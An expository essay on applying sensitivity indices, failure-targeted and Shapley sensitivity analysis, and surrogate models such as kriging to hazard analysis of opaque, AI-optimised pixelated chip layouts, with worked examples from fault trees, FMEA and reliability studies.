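# Sensitivity analysis, surrogate models and system identification for finding how opaque designs fail

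## What hazard analysis needs from a design

Sensitivity analysis, surrogate modelling and system identification are families of methods for learning how a system behaves by running it on chosen inputs and recording its outputs. A sensitivity analysis divides the variation in the output among the inputs. A surrogate model is an approximation of the system's response that is quick to compute and is fitted to a limited number of runs. System identification uses recorded inputs and outputs to build a model whose parts, equations or states people can read. Engineers use all three, often on computer simulations too slow to run as many times as they would like.

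The same methods are relevant to the safety of opaque designs, whose behaviour reviewers can observe but whose working principle they cannot trace. Optimisation programs now produce such designs by rearranging material until the result meets a specification. A reviewer can still study one as a black box, choosing inputs and observing only the outputs. It is an open question whether this is enough for a hazard analysis, the structured search for the ways a system can cause harm, the causes of that harm and the safeguards against it.

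The hazard analysis methods engineers use, such as fault tree analysis, failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA) and the hazard and operability study (HAZOP), require named parts, an intended function for each part, and known causal links between the parts. A person who designs a machine piece by piece already has this information. Regulators rely on these methods too. In *Fault Tree Analysis*, a survey of more than 150 papers, Ruijters and Stoelinga note that European machinery law requires manufacturers to determine and document the risks of what they build, and that the US Federal Aviation Administration lists fault trees among its tools for hazard analysis.

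### Fault trees, FMEA and HAZOP

A fault tree starts from one undesired outcome, called the top event. The analyst works out what could cause it, then what could cause each of those causes, and connects them with logic gates. An AND gate passes failure upward only if every event beneath it occurs, an OR gate if at least one does, and a voting gate if a set number do, such as two out of three. The branches end in basic events, usually the failure of a single component. Engineers at Bell Labs introduced the technique in the early 1960s for a ballistic missile, and according to NASA's *Fault Tree Handbook with Aerospace Applications* (2002), analysts needed only three trees to cover the Minuteman missile.

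Ruijters and Stoelinga analyze a small computer with a bus (the wiring that carries data between the parts), one power supply, two processors and three memory units. The computer fails if the bus fails or if both processing units fail, and a processing unit fails if its processor, the shared power supply or any two memory units fail. Tracing these conditions back to individual parts gives six minimal cut sets, which are sets of events that together cause the failure and none of which can be left out. These are the bus alone, the power supply alone, the two processors together, and each of the three possible pairs of memory units. Reviewers look first at the sets with one member, because there a single fault takes down the whole machine. If every part had an independent 1% chance of failing, the bus and the power supply would contribute 0.01 each and the four pairs 0.0001 each, so the computer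 would have about a 2% chance of failing, nearly always because of the bus or the power supply.

Hazard analysis requires a list of parts and a diagram of how they depend on one another. According to NASA's handbook, a fault tree covers only the faults that the analyst judges realistic, not every possible cause of failure. A diamond in the tree marks an event that the analyst leaves unexplained for lack of information or because it seems unimportant.

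FMEA runs in the opposite direction. The analyst goes through the parts, writes down how each can fail, and works forward to the consequences. For the same computer, part of the worksheet might look like this:

| Part | Its function | How it can fail | Effect on the computer | Safeguard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Power supply | Feeds both processors | No output | Both processors stop and the computer fails | A second supply |
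| Bus | Carries data between parts | Broken connection | The computer fails | A second bus |
| One memory unit | Holds data for both processors | Stops responding | None while the other two work | An alarm, so that somebody replaces it |

Engineers in defence, avionics, car making and the railways use such lists, and they can add a criticality score to each row where they know the failure rates. The analysis requires the function column because a part fails when it stops doing what it was meant to do. An analyst who does not know a part's function cannot tell a failure from a harmless change.

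A HAZOP, which is common in the chemical industry, examines deviations in a process. The team combines guidewords such as "no", "insufficient" or "incorrect" with parameters such as coolant or reactant, and considers whether each combination could arise at each component. In a reactor with a cooling jacket, "no coolant" leads the team to consider a stopped pump or a closed valve, then rising temperature in the vessel, then perhaps an automatic shutdown triggered by loss of flow. "Insufficient coolant" leads them to a partly blocked pipe and a slower version of the same accident, which a shutdown set to trip at zero flow would miss. The guidewords have meaning only in relation to what the designer intended, so somebody has to know how much coolant the designer wanted in that pipe, and why.

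### A layout with no parts list

Conventional radio chips come with this kind of knowledge. Their passives are the shaped metal on a radio-frequency integrated circuit (RFIC) that guides and matches signals without amplifying them. *Can Language Models See the Circuit in Pixelated RFIC Passives?* (Zhou and Sengupta, 2026) describes how designers have traditionally started from textbook templates built out of inductors, capacitors, resistors and transmission lines, in which each structure has one fixed function. "They are fundamentally handcrafted," Sengupta said of wireless chips in Princeton University's *Princeton will lead U.S. effort to design better chips for wireless communication*. Because each structure's function is known, a reviewer could begin an FMEA from the drawing.

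In inverse design, the engineer specifies the response she wants, and a program searches for a shape that produces it. In the pixelated version, the shape is a grid of tiles, each either metal or blank. The search has to score many trial layouts, and a full electromagnetic simulation of each would be slow. Karahan, Liu and Sengupta (2023), in *Deep-Learning-Based Inverse-Designed Millimeter-Wave Passives and Power Amplifiers*, therefore trained a neural network to replace the simulator during the search. The network predicts the scattering parameters of an arbitrary flat metal structure on the chip, which describe how much of a signal each port reflects and how much it passes to the other ports. The search often uses a genetic algorithm, which keeps a population of layouts, scores them, and breeds new ones from the best with random changes.

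Other groups use much the same method. *Inverse Design of Compact and Wideband Inverted Doherty Power Amplifiers* (2026) describes a network trained on 5,000 simulated layouts, each encoded as a 15×15 grid of ones and zeros, and a prototype that the engineers built. *Deep Learning-Driven Inverse Design of Doherty Power Amplifiers Using Pixelated Combiners* (2026) describes a network that was trained on about 75,000 simulated circuits and gives an answer in under a millisecond.

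The designs that drew press attention came from Karahan, Sengupta and colleagues at Princeton and the Indian Institute of Technology, who published them in *Nature Communications* in December 2024. Sullivan (2025) reports in Princeton's own account, *Researchers leverage AI for wireless chip design*, that generating a complex structure takes minutes, compared with weeks for conventional algorithms. The fabricated chips worked and, according to Live Science's *AI-designed chips are so weird that 'humans cannot really understand them'*, outperformed existing designs, although many of the layouts the program generated did not work. The group's 2023 amplifier, built around one seemingly arbitrary layout, had already covered 30 to 94 GHz.

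"Humans cannot really understand them, but they can work better," Sengupta told Sullivan. The physics of the tiles is ordinary electromagnetism, and a simulator can predict what comes out of the ports, but nobody can say in general which piece of metal does what. Zhou and Sengupta, whose paper tests whether a language model can read such layouts as circuits, write that there has been little study of how the structures work, and that engineers have no established way to diagnose shifts in performance after fabrication. Lalanne and Miller (2026) make a similar complaint about optimised optical devices in *The hidden dimension in nanophotonics design*. Their open questions include whether the designs tolerate imperfections, which a hazard analyst would want settled first.

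An FMEA of an 18×18 layout, one of the sizes that Zhou and Sengupta studied, would have 324 rows, one per tile, and an empty function column. Some tiles form islands connected to nothing, and others touch their neighbours only at a corner. The analyst could still delete or add tiles one at a time in simulation and record the effects, which would take 324 runs. Covering every pair would take 52,326 runs and every triple about 5.6 million, and the table would still list effects without reasons. A HAZOP team could apply its guidewords at the ports ("more reflection", "no output") but not inside the layout, because no designer intended a particular current in any tile. A fault tree would have a well-defined top event, but directly beneath it would be a diamond, the symbol for an event that is not developed further.

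Comparing the layout with similar layouts does not help much either, because there are so many of them. Sengupta says that a chip has more possible configurations than the universe has atoms. This is true for a single 18×18 grid, which has 2³²⁴ (about 3 × 10⁹⁷) configurations, while the usual estimate for the universe is about 10⁸⁰ atoms.

### The design as a function

A reviewer who cannot start a hazard analysis from a design's parts can start from its behaviour, which can be written as a function y = g(x). The vector x holds the inputs, the conditions that can vary from one use or one unit to the next. For an amplifier in a car's radar, these might be the chip's temperature, the supply voltage, the antenna's electrical load, and small errors in the width of the metal. The output y is the quantity of interest, which is whatever a study chooses to measure, such as the signal power lost on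 the way to the antenna.

The input distribution assigns probabilities to the input values that the design is expected to meet. The design fails when g(x) exceeds a threshold t. If low outputs are dangerous, negating the output puts the problem in this form. The failure region is the set of x with g(x) > t. The failure boundary, which reliability engineers call the limit state, is the surface separating that region from the safe inputs. The failure probability, p = P(g(x) > t), is the chance that inputs drawn from the input distribution fall in the failure region.

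The threshold turns a continuous output into the yes-or-no event that a fault tree needs. NASA's handbook treats every outcome as binary and notes that partial failures, such as a valve that opens halfway, are hard to model. The value of p depends on both the design and its surroundings. An amplifier has the same failure region in a laboratory as in a car parked in the desert, but a very different p.

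The designers' neural network predicts a layout's response under fixed conditions, whereas the reviewer's g describes how the response of a fixed layout changes with the conditions. A fast, accurate surrogate left over from the design process therefore can't predict the effects of heat or a mismatched antenna unless it was trained on them.

A reviewer can learn different things about g depending on whether it is a simulation or a physical article. In a simulation the reviewer can set every input exactly, repeat a run and get the same answer, push the design to failure without destroying hardware, and read off the currents inside the metal. The constraint is speed. Zhou and Sengupta report a few minutes of electromagnetic simulation for each round of edits. At three minutes a run, a million runs in sequence would take nearly six years, while a surrogate at a millisecond a run would finish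 in about seventeen minutes. Simulation results also describe only the model. A test on a manufactured chip includes whatever the modeller left out, but it also brings noise, differences between units, and inputs that the tester can measure but not set, such as an error in metal width. Applying results from one to the other requires separate evidence. *Machine Learning Assisted Inverse Design of Pixelated mmWave Patch Antennas* (2026) reports four antennas that met their target in full-wave simulation but had not yet been fabricated to measure the gap between simulation and hardware. A reviewer working from those results would know the failure region only in simulation.

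### What a reviewer could recover

Suppose the reviewer can run g as often as the budget allows. Call what she hopes to get out of it failure-relevant structure. It comes in four kinds:

1. Which inputs matter for failure. Perhaps temperature and antenna load do, while supply voltage hardly does.
2. Where the failure region lies, for instance at temperatures above 90 °C when the antenna load is also far from its nominal value.
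3. Which combinations cause failure, stated as minimal cut sets. Here the set would be {temperature above 90 °C, badly mismatched antenna}, since neither is enough alone.
4. The internal path from cause to effect: heat changes the response of some particular stretch of metal, the signal reflects there, and the amplifier behind it overheats.

A complete map of the failure region would show which inputs and combinations of inputs cause failure, but converting it into cut sets takes some care. An ordinary fault tree is coherent, meaning that an additional fault never repairs the system, but inputs to an opaque design need not behave that way. For example, if heat lowers a structure's operating frequency and slightly undersized tiles raise it, either deviation alone might cause failure while the two together cancel out. Ruijters and Stoelinga point out that such cases require an extra NOT gate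 and that, in conventional practice, they often indicate a modelling error. In a pixelated layout, they may instead reflect how the design actually behaves.

Even a perfect map of responses at a chip's ports does not determine the signal's path inside it. According to *K-TRAIL* (2026), a paper on generating radio layouts, many distinct geometries can produce nearly identical scattering responses over a finite frequency band and a finite set of ports, and this is especially true of pixelated ones. Two chips could agree in every test a reviewer ran and still carry the signal through different metal. The reviewer of a pixelated chip has the layout as well as the port responses, but she still has to work out what the layout does.

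People who think about such reviews disagree about how much of this structure is necessary and how much is achievable. Practitioners of sensitivity analysis can argue that ranking the inputs by their contribution to failure is enough, because the ranking shows which conditions to control. Reliability engineers who build surrogates want the failure boundary itself, and hold that a fast approximation trained on well-chosen runs will supply it. Those who want to reconstruct the mechanism hold that no safeguard deserves trust until somebody can trace the internal path it is supposed to interrupt. Sceptics of probing reply that when a failure would be catastrophic, no feasible number of runs can establish that the design is safe, however the reviewer interprets the results.

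## The case for sensitivity indices

The people who argue that a ranking of inputs is enough mostly work with simulations too slow to explore freely. The Russian mathematician Ilya Sobol' defined the indices the field relies on most, Andrea Saltelli helped make them practical to estimate, and groups in the French nuclear and aerospace industries have applied them to simulations of accidents, aircraft and satellites. Iooss and Lemaître (2014), of EDF, the utility that runs France's nuclear plants, write in *A review on global sensitivity analysis methods* that analysts hope to find the inputs that matter most, identify those that hardly matter and fix them at their nominal values, and map the output over a range of interest. The review also lists justifying a system's design safety among the uses.

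The case for sensitivity indices rests partly on experience, which has often shown that only a few of a model's inputs have much influence. If a reviewer of the radar amplifier learns that chip temperature and antenna load account for nearly all the variation in lost signal power, she knows where to put sensors, tighten tolerances and concentrate tests. She would learn as much this way about an opaque layout as about a textbook one.

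Earlier analysts used local methods, which measure how fast the output changes when each input is varied slightly around its nominal value. But accidents tend to happen far from nominal values. From the late 1980s, statisticians developed global methods, which vary all the inputs at once over their whole distributions.

### Dividing up the variance

The central idea is to split the variance of the output into pieces that belong to particular inputs or groups of inputs. With three independent inputs, any design function g with a finite variance splits into a constant, three terms in one input, three in two inputs and one in all three:

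g(X) = g₀ + g₁ + g₂ + g₃ + g₁₂ + g₁₃ + g₂₃ + g₁₂₃

Here g₀ is the mean output. g₁ is E[Y | X₁] − g₀, the average output at a given value of X₁ minus the overall mean. g₁₂ is E[Y | X₁, X₂] − g₁ − g₂ − g₀, the joint effect of X₁ and X₂ beyond the sum of their separate effects. The later terms follow the same pattern.

Built this way, any two different terms multiply to zero on average. Consider g₁ and g₁₂. Averaging g₁₂ over X₂ with X₁ held fixed gives zero, because the subtraction has already removed everything that X₁ explains alone, and g₁ stays constant during that averaging. Francom and Nachtsheim (2025), in *A Review and Comparison of Different Sensitivity Analysis Techniques in Practice*, written at Los Alamos National Laboratory, give the remaining derivation in four steps: square both sides, subtract g₀², take the expectation of both sides, and rewrite the expected squares as variances.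 The cross products vanish and leave

Var(Y) = V₁ + V₂ + V₃ + V₁₂ + V₁₃ + V₂₃ + V₁₂₃

where each V is the variance of the matching term. The first-order index of X₁ is the share that X₁ explains by itself:

S₁ = V₁ / Var(Y) = Var(E[Y | X₁]) / Var(Y)

The total index adds every interaction in which X₁ takes part:

T₁ = (V₁ + V₁₂ + V₁₃ + V₁₂₃) / Var(Y) = 1 − Var(E[Y | X₂, X₃]) / Var(Y)

The right-hand form shows that T₁ is the share of the original variance that would remain, on average, if the reviewer learned the exact value of every input except X₁.

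The variance of a design's output splits into 2^d − 1 pieces for d inputs, or 262,143 pieces for 18 inputs. Analysts therefore usually estimate only two numbers per input, the first-order and total indices. An input acts alone if its two indices are equal and interacts with at least one other input if they differ, though the difference does not identify which. A total index of exactly zero means that the input has no effect anywhere the input distribution reaches, so the reviewer can hold it constant.

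The Ishigami function, a standard test case, shows why the two indices have to go together. Its three inputs are independent and uniform between −π and π, and with the usual constants a = 7 and b = 0.1 the output is

Y = sin X₁ + 7 sin² X₂ + 0.1 X₃⁴ sin X₁

If X₃ is fixed at any value and the other two inputs are averaged over, both terms in sin X₁ average to zero and the middle term averages to 3.5. The mean output is therefore 3.5 whatever X₃ is, so the first-order index of X₃ is zero. Yet X₃ controls how strongly X₁ affects the output, because sin X₁ is multiplied by 1 + 0.1X₃⁴, which rises from 1 in the middle of X₃'s range to about 10.7 at either end. The variance of Y is 13.84, of which 3.37 comes from the interaction between X₁ and X₃.

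| Input | First-order index | Total index |
|---|---|---|
| X₁ | 0.31 | 0.56 |
| X₂ | 0.44 | 0.44 |
| X₃ | 0 | 0.24 |

An engineer who varied X₃ while holding X₁ at its nominal value of zero would see no change in the output. A ranking by first-order indices would also put X₃ last, so she might stop controlling the input that turns a mild oscillation into a violent one. The total index of 0.24 prevents that mistake, which is an advantage of sensitivity indices over changing one input at a time.

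### What the indices cost

Very few real designs have a formula to integrate, so analysts estimate the indices by sampling. The usual method starts with two tables, A and B, each with N random rows, where a row is one complete set of input values. For each input i, the analyst makes a copy of A, called Aᵢ, and replaces that input's column with the same column from B. With d inputs there are d + 2 tables, so running the design on every row takes N(d + 2) runs.

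Each row of A matches the same row of Aᵢ except in input i, so any difference between their outputs is due to input i, including its interactions with the other inputs. The average of (g(A) − g(Aᵢ))², divided by 2Var(Y), estimates the total index. Corresponding rows of B and Aᵢ match only in input i, so their outputs are correlated only to the extent that input i alone shifts the average output. The average of g(B) × (g(Aᵢ) − g(A)), divided by Var(Y), estimates the first-order index.

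In *Industrial Application of Multidisciplinary Design Optimization with Uncertainties*, Sapin, Cousin and colleagues (2026), engineers from Airbus and the IRT Saint Exupéry research institute, ran this procedure on a pair of telecommunication satellites that share one launcher. They described each satellite with nine uncertain quantities, such as the efficiency of its electric thrusters and the accuracy of its propellant gauge. With 18 inputs and N set at 1,000, the analysis took 1,000 × (18 + 2) = 20,000 runs of a model that couples launch, orbit raising, station-keeping and electric power.

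The study produced a table of total indices for seven outputs. The time the first satellite needs to climb to its working orbit depends almost entirely on two inputs, its thrusters' specific impulse (51%) and efficiency (48%) during the climb. Uncertainty in one satellite had no visible effect on the other's propellant use, dry mass or climb time. The engineers knew from their diagram that only the launcher connects the two satellites, but a reviewer who had never seen the diagram could have inferred this modest piece of internal structure from the table, which was computed from inputs and outputs alone.

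Six of the 18 inputs had little influence on any output, so the engineers left them out of the next stage, in which a surrogate replaced the full model. This did not reduce the number of runs needed to fit the surrogate. Fitting it with all 18 inputs had taken only 40 runs, while the sensitivity study took 20,000 runs, or 500 times as many. At the three minutes a run assumed earlier for electromagnetic simulation, that many runs would take about six weeks.

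N = 1,000 is not an especially large sample. According to Iooss and Lemaître, estimating the index of a single input to within 10% can take 10,000 runs. Estimating indices through a surrogate can take far fewer model runs. Francom and Nachtsheim analysed a ten-parameter model of metal strength and found that a surrogate fitted to 1,000 runs gave indices matching those from two million direct runs.

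Morris screening is a first pass that takes few runs. It starts from a random point on a coarse grid, moves one input at a time by a fixed step Δ, and records the elementary effect of each move, which is the change in output divided by Δ. A path that moves each of the d inputs once takes d + 1 runs, and analysts usually make between four and ten paths. The average size of an input's elementary effects measures its influence, and their spread shows whether that influence varies across the input space. The variation can come from a curved response or an interaction with other inputs, and the method does not separate the two.

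Iooss and Lemaître applied it to a simple flood model with eight inputs, in which a river may rise above a dyke that protects an industrial site. After 45 runs they could fix three inputs (the river's width, length and upstream level) and leave them out of the more computationally demanding analysis. Francom and Nachtsheim used 44 runs on their metal model, and the parameter that stood out later accounted for about 70% of the variance on its own in the full analysis.

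If a reviewer of an opaque layout treats a small error in the size of each tile of an 18×18 grid as a separate input, four Morris paths take 4 × 325 = 1,300 runs, or 65 hours at three minutes each. The two-table method with N = 1,000 would take 326,000 runs, or nearly two years.

### Variance is not failure

Variance-based sensitivity indices show which inputs make the output vary. These can be entirely different from the inputs that make it cross a threshold, which are the ones a hazard analysis has to identify.

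Suppose a design has three independent inputs, each uniform between 0 and 1. The output Y equals X₁ unless X₂ and X₃ both exceed 0.99, in which case it equals X₁ + 1. The design fails when Y exceeds 1. Since X₁ never exceeds 1, failure happens only when X₂ and X₃ both exceed 0.99, which has probability 0.01 × 0.01, or one in ten thousand.

The variance of X₁ is 1/12, about 0.0833, and the rare jump adds only 0.0001, so the index of X₁ is 0.999. The total indices of X₂ and X₃ are each about 0.0012. Under the usual interpretation, a reviewer needs to study only X₁ and can fix the other two inputs at their nominal values. Her model would then show no failures, although the design would still have all of them.

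She would also be unlikely to see the problem in her data. A thousand independent runs contain no failures about 90% of the time, since 0.9999 to the power 1,000 is 0.905. The two-table method recombines columns, so with N = 1,000 its 5,000 runs contain 4,000 different pairings of X₂ with X₃, but it still misses every failure about two times in three. When that happens, the estimated total indices of X₂ and X₃ are exactly zero, which is supposed to mean that an input is safe to ignore.

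Defenders of the method can answer that the true total index was not zero, which was a warning. If an analyst redraws one input at random and holds the others fixed, the probability that the output shifts by c or more is at most 2T × Var(Y)/c², where T is the input's total index. For X₂ and a shift of 1, this bound is about 0.0002, which is also the exact probability. So a total index known precisely does limit how often an input can cause a large jump. But to exclude jumps of this size and rarity, the reviewer would have to know that T is below about 0.001, and analysts commonly treat an index of a few per cent as negligible. Sapin and colleagues, for example, set aside inputs whose indices together stayed below 10%.

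Replacing variance with another summary of the output does not necessarily help. Francom and Nachtsheim describe the delta index, which measures how much the whole distribution of the output changes when an input is fixed. On their metal model, it reversed the order of the second and third most important parameters. But for X₂ in the example above, the delta index is about 0.0002, smaller still, because failures make up only a ten-thousandth of the distribution.

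Ten Morris screening paths on a grid with the levels 0, 1/3, 2/3 and 1 take 40 runs and have about an 87% chance of finding this failure by visiting the corner where X₂ and X₃ both equal 1. The chance is this high by luck, because the failure region includes a grid point. If the dangerous range for each input were 0.50 to 0.51, no path on that grid would land in it.

Iooss and Lemaître already make this distinction in their review, which covers the overall variability of the output and names the probability of exceeding a threshold as a separate quantity under active research. The distinction matters less in the satellite study, whose engineers computed indices at a design point where two of the requirements, on climb time and propellant, failed in about half of all draws. When an output exceeds its limit about half the time, the inputs that cause most of its variation are largely the ones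 that push it past the limit. As failures become rarer, the inputs that cause most of the variation become a poorer guide to the inputs that cause failure. Failures are rare in most designs that anybody would consider putting into service.

### Indices computed on failure itself

Proponents of sensitivity indices reply that analysts can keep the method but change the output it analyses. The new output equals 1 if the design fails and 0 if it does not, and dividing its variance among the inputs gives target indices. *Target and Conditional Sensitivity Analysis with Emphasis on Dependence Measures* (2018) credits the first systematic study of the approach to a 2014 dissertation by Lemaître, co-author of the EDF review.

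Write F for the event of failure, with p its probability as before. The variance of a quantity that equals 1 with probability p and 0 otherwise is p(1 − p), so the first-order and total target indices of input i are

target Sᵢ = Var(P(F | Xᵢ)) / p(1 − p)

target Tᵢ = 1 − Var(P(F | all inputs except Xᵢ)) / p(1 − p)

Applied to the hidden pair, they reverse the ranking:

| Input | First-order index of Y | Total index of Y | First-order target index | Total target index |
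|---|---|---|---|---|
| X₁ | 0.999 | 0.999 | 0 | 0 |
| X₂ | 0.00001 | 0.0012 | 0.0099 | 0.99 |
| X₃ | 0.00001 | 0.0012 | 0.0099 | 0.99 |

X₁ drops out altogether. X₂ and X₃ have total indices near 1 and first-order indices near 0, the mark of a failure that needs both of them. Knowing that X₂ is in its top hundredth raises the chance of failure only from 0.01% to 1%, so X₂ alone explains little. Knowing everything except X₂ still leaves almost all the uncertainty about whether the design will fail. (The arithmetic for failures that need more than two inputs comes later.)

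*Developments and applications of Shapley effects to reliability-oriented sensitivity analysis* (2021) distinguishes this from conditional sensitivity analysis, which examines the influence of the inputs once the output has passed the threshold. In the hidden pair, X₁ has no effect on whether the design fails, but Y equals X₁ + 1 inside the failure region, so X₁ fully determines how far past the limit the design goes. A reviewer who cares about severity as well as frequency would want both analyses.

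Estimating target indices directly takes many runs, because the new output is 0 in nearly every run and a difference between two zeros gives no information. The tests of this approach in *Density modification based reliability sensitivity analysis* (2012) started from two tables of 100,000 rows each, which for a function of four inputs means 600,000 runs for a single set of indices. Ehre, Papaioannou and Straub (2023), in *Variance-based reliability sensitivity with dependent inputs using failure samples*, judge that the direct estimator often converges too slowly to be practical.

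A rewriting gets around this. Bayes' rule turns the probability of failure at a given value of an input into a comparison between two distributions of that input:

P(F | Xᵢ = x) = p × f(x | F) / f(x)

Here f(x) is the input's ordinary probability density, which the reviewer has already specified, and f(x | F) is its density among failures. Substituting this into the first-order target index gives

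target Sᵢ = p/(1 − p) × Var(f(Xᵢ | F) / f(Xᵢ))

To use this formula, the reviewer needs an estimate of p and a set of inputs at which the design failed. Sampling methods for estimating a small failure probability produce both, so the indices require no further runs. It is also easy to explain to a committee that an input matters to failure if its values among the failures look different from its values in general.

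In the hidden-pair example, X₂ is uniform between 0.99 and 1 among failures, so its density there is 100 instead of 1. The ratio of the two densities is 100 on that interval and 0 elsewhere, with mean 1 and variance 99. Multiplying the variance by p/(1 − p), about 0.0001, gives the index of 0.0099 shown in the table. For X₁ the two densities are identical, so the ratio is 1 everywhere and the index is zero.

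Total target indices are harder to get this way. The index for one input requires the joint density of all the others, and density estimates from samples get worse quickly as the number of dimensions grows. Ehre and colleagues note that the standard technique, which adds up small smooth bumps centred on the sample points, limits the total indices to problems with few inputs.

Even perfect target indices don't show the hazard analyst where in an input's range failures occur. The table above, for example, doesn't show that the danger begins at 0.99, at the top of the range. To find that, the reviewer has to look at the failure points themselves. Iooss and Lemaître plot 10,000 runs of their flood model as lines crossing one axis per input and highlight the 5% with the highest overflow. The highlighted lines bunch at high river flow and at low values of the Strickler coefficient, which describes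 the riverbed. Plots like this work well when one or two inputs dominate, but someone has to spot the pattern by eye.

### Inputs that move together

So far every input has varied independently of the others, but in service inputs often vary together. The heat that warms a car's chip may also make its supply voltage sag, and wind dries out the fuel for a forest fire.

When inputs are dependent, sensitivity indices no longer divide the output's variance into separate shares. Suppose the signal loss in an amplifier rises linearly with chip temperature and depends on nothing else, and that temperature and supply voltage are jointly normal with a correlation of −0.8. The first-order index of temperature is 1, and that of voltage is 0.64, because voltage helps to predict temperature and therefore the loss. The two add up to 1.64. The total index of temperature is 0.36, lower than its first-order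 index, because voltage already accounts for 64% of the variance in temperature.

Iooss and Prieur (2017), in *Shapley effects for sensitivity analysis with correlated inputs*, examine a remedy from game theory. In a cooperative game the Shapley value divides the winnings among players according to what each adds when joining a team, averaged over every order in which the players could arrive. For a sensitivity analysis the inputs are the players, and the worth of a group u is the share of variance that the group explains, known as its closed index:

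C(u) = Var(E[Y | inputs in u]) / Var(Y)

If temperature is added first, it contributes 1 and voltage contributes nothing. If voltage is added first, it contributes 0.64 and temperature contributes the remaining 0.36. Averaging over the two orders gives 0.68 for temperature and 0.32 for voltage. Shapley effects are never negative and always sum to 1, so they are easy to read as percentages however strongly the inputs depend on one another.

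Reading Shapley effects as causes is riskier. The supply voltage has no effect on the amplifier in this example, yet it receives nearly a third of the credit, and steadying it would prevent no failures. Monteiro, Morio and colleagues (2026), in *High-dimensional reliability-oriented Shapley effects estimation*, acknowledge this limitation and also note that the effects do not distinguish interaction from dependence. Ehre and colleagues prefer to compute separate indices for an input's influence with and without its dependence on the others, which takes more numbers but keeps the two apart.

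Replacing Y with the failure indicator gives target Shapley effects. In the hidden pair they are 0.5 for X₂, 0.5 for X₃ and 0 for X₁, which correctly identifies the inputs that cause failure. But the effects would be the same if either input could cause failure alone with equal probability, so Shapley effects alone can't distinguish the two cases. In a fault tree, the hidden pair has one minimal cut set containing two events, while the alternative has two cut sets with one event each. With independent inputs, the first-order target indices separate the cases. They are about 0.01 each when both inputs are necessary and 0.5 each when either is sufficient.

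### Beyond ten inputs

Until recently, methods for estimating target Shapley effects worked only with about ten inputs or fewer. The 2021 paper estimated them from ordinary random samples, which takes far too many runs when failure is rare. *Shapley effect estimation in reliability-oriented sensitivity analysis with correlated inputs* (2022) reduced the number of runs by reusing a sample drawn from near the failure region. Both methods treat neighbouring sample points as if they had the same input values, which is a poor approximation when there are many inputs because no point has close neighbours.

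Monteiro and colleagues, who work mainly in Toulouse at the university's mathematics institute and at the aerospace laboratory ONERA, extend the failure-sample formula from single inputs to groups of any size:

target C(u) = p/(1 − p) × (E[f(X_u | F) / f(X_u) | F] − 1)

X_u is the set of inputs in the group. The expectation is over failures only, so a set of failure points is enough to estimate it. The procedure fits a density to half of the points and averages the ratio over the other half. Thirty inputs have more than a billion possible groups, so the procedure draws random arrival orders instead of evaluating every group. With 100 orders, it needs 2,900 closed indices.

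The most demanding test was a weighted sum of 30 correlated, normally distributed inputs with a failure probability of about 0.001. It was the team's only case above ten inputs with reference values, because the exact closed indices can be derived from theory. Estimates of three closed indices, for groups of 12, 22 and 27 inputs, stabilized after 5,000 to 6,000 failure points. The team then repeated the whole Shapley estimation 100 times with fresh samples of 5,000 failures. The results agreed well with the references, except for one input whose effect was harder to estimate precisely but had the right order of magnitude. A single run, which is what a practitioner would do, tended to miss the reference values, which the team attribute to the limited number of arrival orders.

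The choice of density estimate greatly affected accuracy and running time. A mixture of five bell-shaped distributions was the most accurate overall and took 1 hour 26 minutes on a desktop computer. Placing a bump on each data point gave very large error bars. A normalising flow, a neural network that bends a simple distribution into a complicated one, took more than 26 hours and had trouble with the largest effects.

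Their fire-spread case is less encouraging. It has ten inputs, including wind speed and the moisture of dead fuel, which have a correlation of −0.8. A fire counts as a failure if it advances faster than 60 centimetres a second, which happens about once in 10,000 draws. All three density estimates agreed on all ten effects, but none reached the reference values. Monteiro and colleagues suggest that the estimators may share an error caused by the complicated input distributions, or that they drew a poor set of arrival orders. Without reference values, a reviewer would have taken the agreement between the three methods as confirmation of their results.

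She would not have seen the problem from the error bars either. They measure how far an estimate is likely to fall from the average the procedure would produce, which is itself wrong if the fitted density is wrong. Monteiro and colleagues say this and call the lack of information about the density's quality the main limitation of their method.

They also ran two cases with 20 inputs and no reference values, to track how the effects changed as a sampling program moved towards failure through a series of rising thresholds. In one, the output includes the terms 5X₁₃ and 5X₃X₄, and all the inputs are independent and normally distributed with a variance of 1. Each term contributes a variance of 25, so an analysis of the raw output would rate X₁₃ and the pair as equally important. X₁₃ did dominate at the first thresholds. By the last ones, near failures with a probability of about one in 100,000,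 its effect had vanished and those of X₃ and X₄ had both grown. Each effect describes only the step from one threshold to the next, so they don't rank the inputs for failure as a whole, but the shift from X₁₃ to the pair shows the hidden-pair problem in a smoother function.

The other case was a credit portfolio. Its 18 interchangeable loans showed no clear pattern, as expected. Two runs of the procedure agreed on the trends for the other two inputs but gave somewhat different values.

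All these estimates need no extra runs only if the reviewer already has thousands of failures. The fire-spread test used 5,400 from plain random sampling, which at one failure in 10,000 draws implies about 54 million runs. That is easy for a short set of equations, but at three minutes a run it would take about 300 years. A reviewer with a slow simulation therefore has to get the failures another way, either by subset simulation, which approaches the failure region in stages, or by replacing the simulation with a surrogate.

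## The case for surrogate models of the failure boundary

Reliability engineers combine the two methods by running subset simulation on a surrogate, which is fast enough to sample millions of times. They run the slow simulation only for the few inputs where the surrogate's prediction is uncertain. Bruno Sudret's group at ETH Zurich is among the main proponents of this approach. *Active learning for structural reliability* (Moustapha, Marelli and Sudret, 2021) surveys the methods and compares 39 of them on 20 test problems.

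To compute the failure probability p, an analyst needs to know only whether each set of inputs is safe or failed. If the radar amplifier fails when it loses more than 3 decibels of signal, it makes no difference whether a surrogate predicts a loss of 8 decibels or 12 at some extreme temperature. The surrogate can be badly wrong over most of the input space as long as it puts each point on the correct side of the threshold. The analyst can therefore concentrate the runs near the failure boundary instead of spreading them evenly.

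Surrogate models can save a large number of simulation runs. The simplest alternative, Monte Carlo simulation, draws N random inputs and counts the failures. Its relative standard error is √((1 − p)/(Np)), so estimating a failure probability p of one in 10,000 to within 10% takes about a million runs, or 5.7 years at three minutes a run. For a problem with four inputs, like the amplifier's, Moustapha and colleagues allowed each method at most 150 runs, which would take seven and a half hours at the same speed.

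The reviewer also gets the boundary itself, so she can find, for example, the temperature at which a mismatched antenna becomes dangerous, and she doesn't have to run the simulation again. She can generate as many failure points as she likes for computing target indices, although some of the surrogate's failures may not be failures of the design.

### Kriging and polynomial chaos

It is easier to work with the margin, m(x) = t − g(x), which is positive where the design is safe and negative where it fails. The failure boundary is where m(x) = 0.

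Kriging, also called Gaussian process regression, takes its name from Danie Krige, a South African mining engineer who estimated ore grades between boreholes. It models the margin as a trend plus a random function whose values at nearby points are strongly correlated. Given the runs so far, it predicts the margin at every other point and gives a standard deviation for each prediction.

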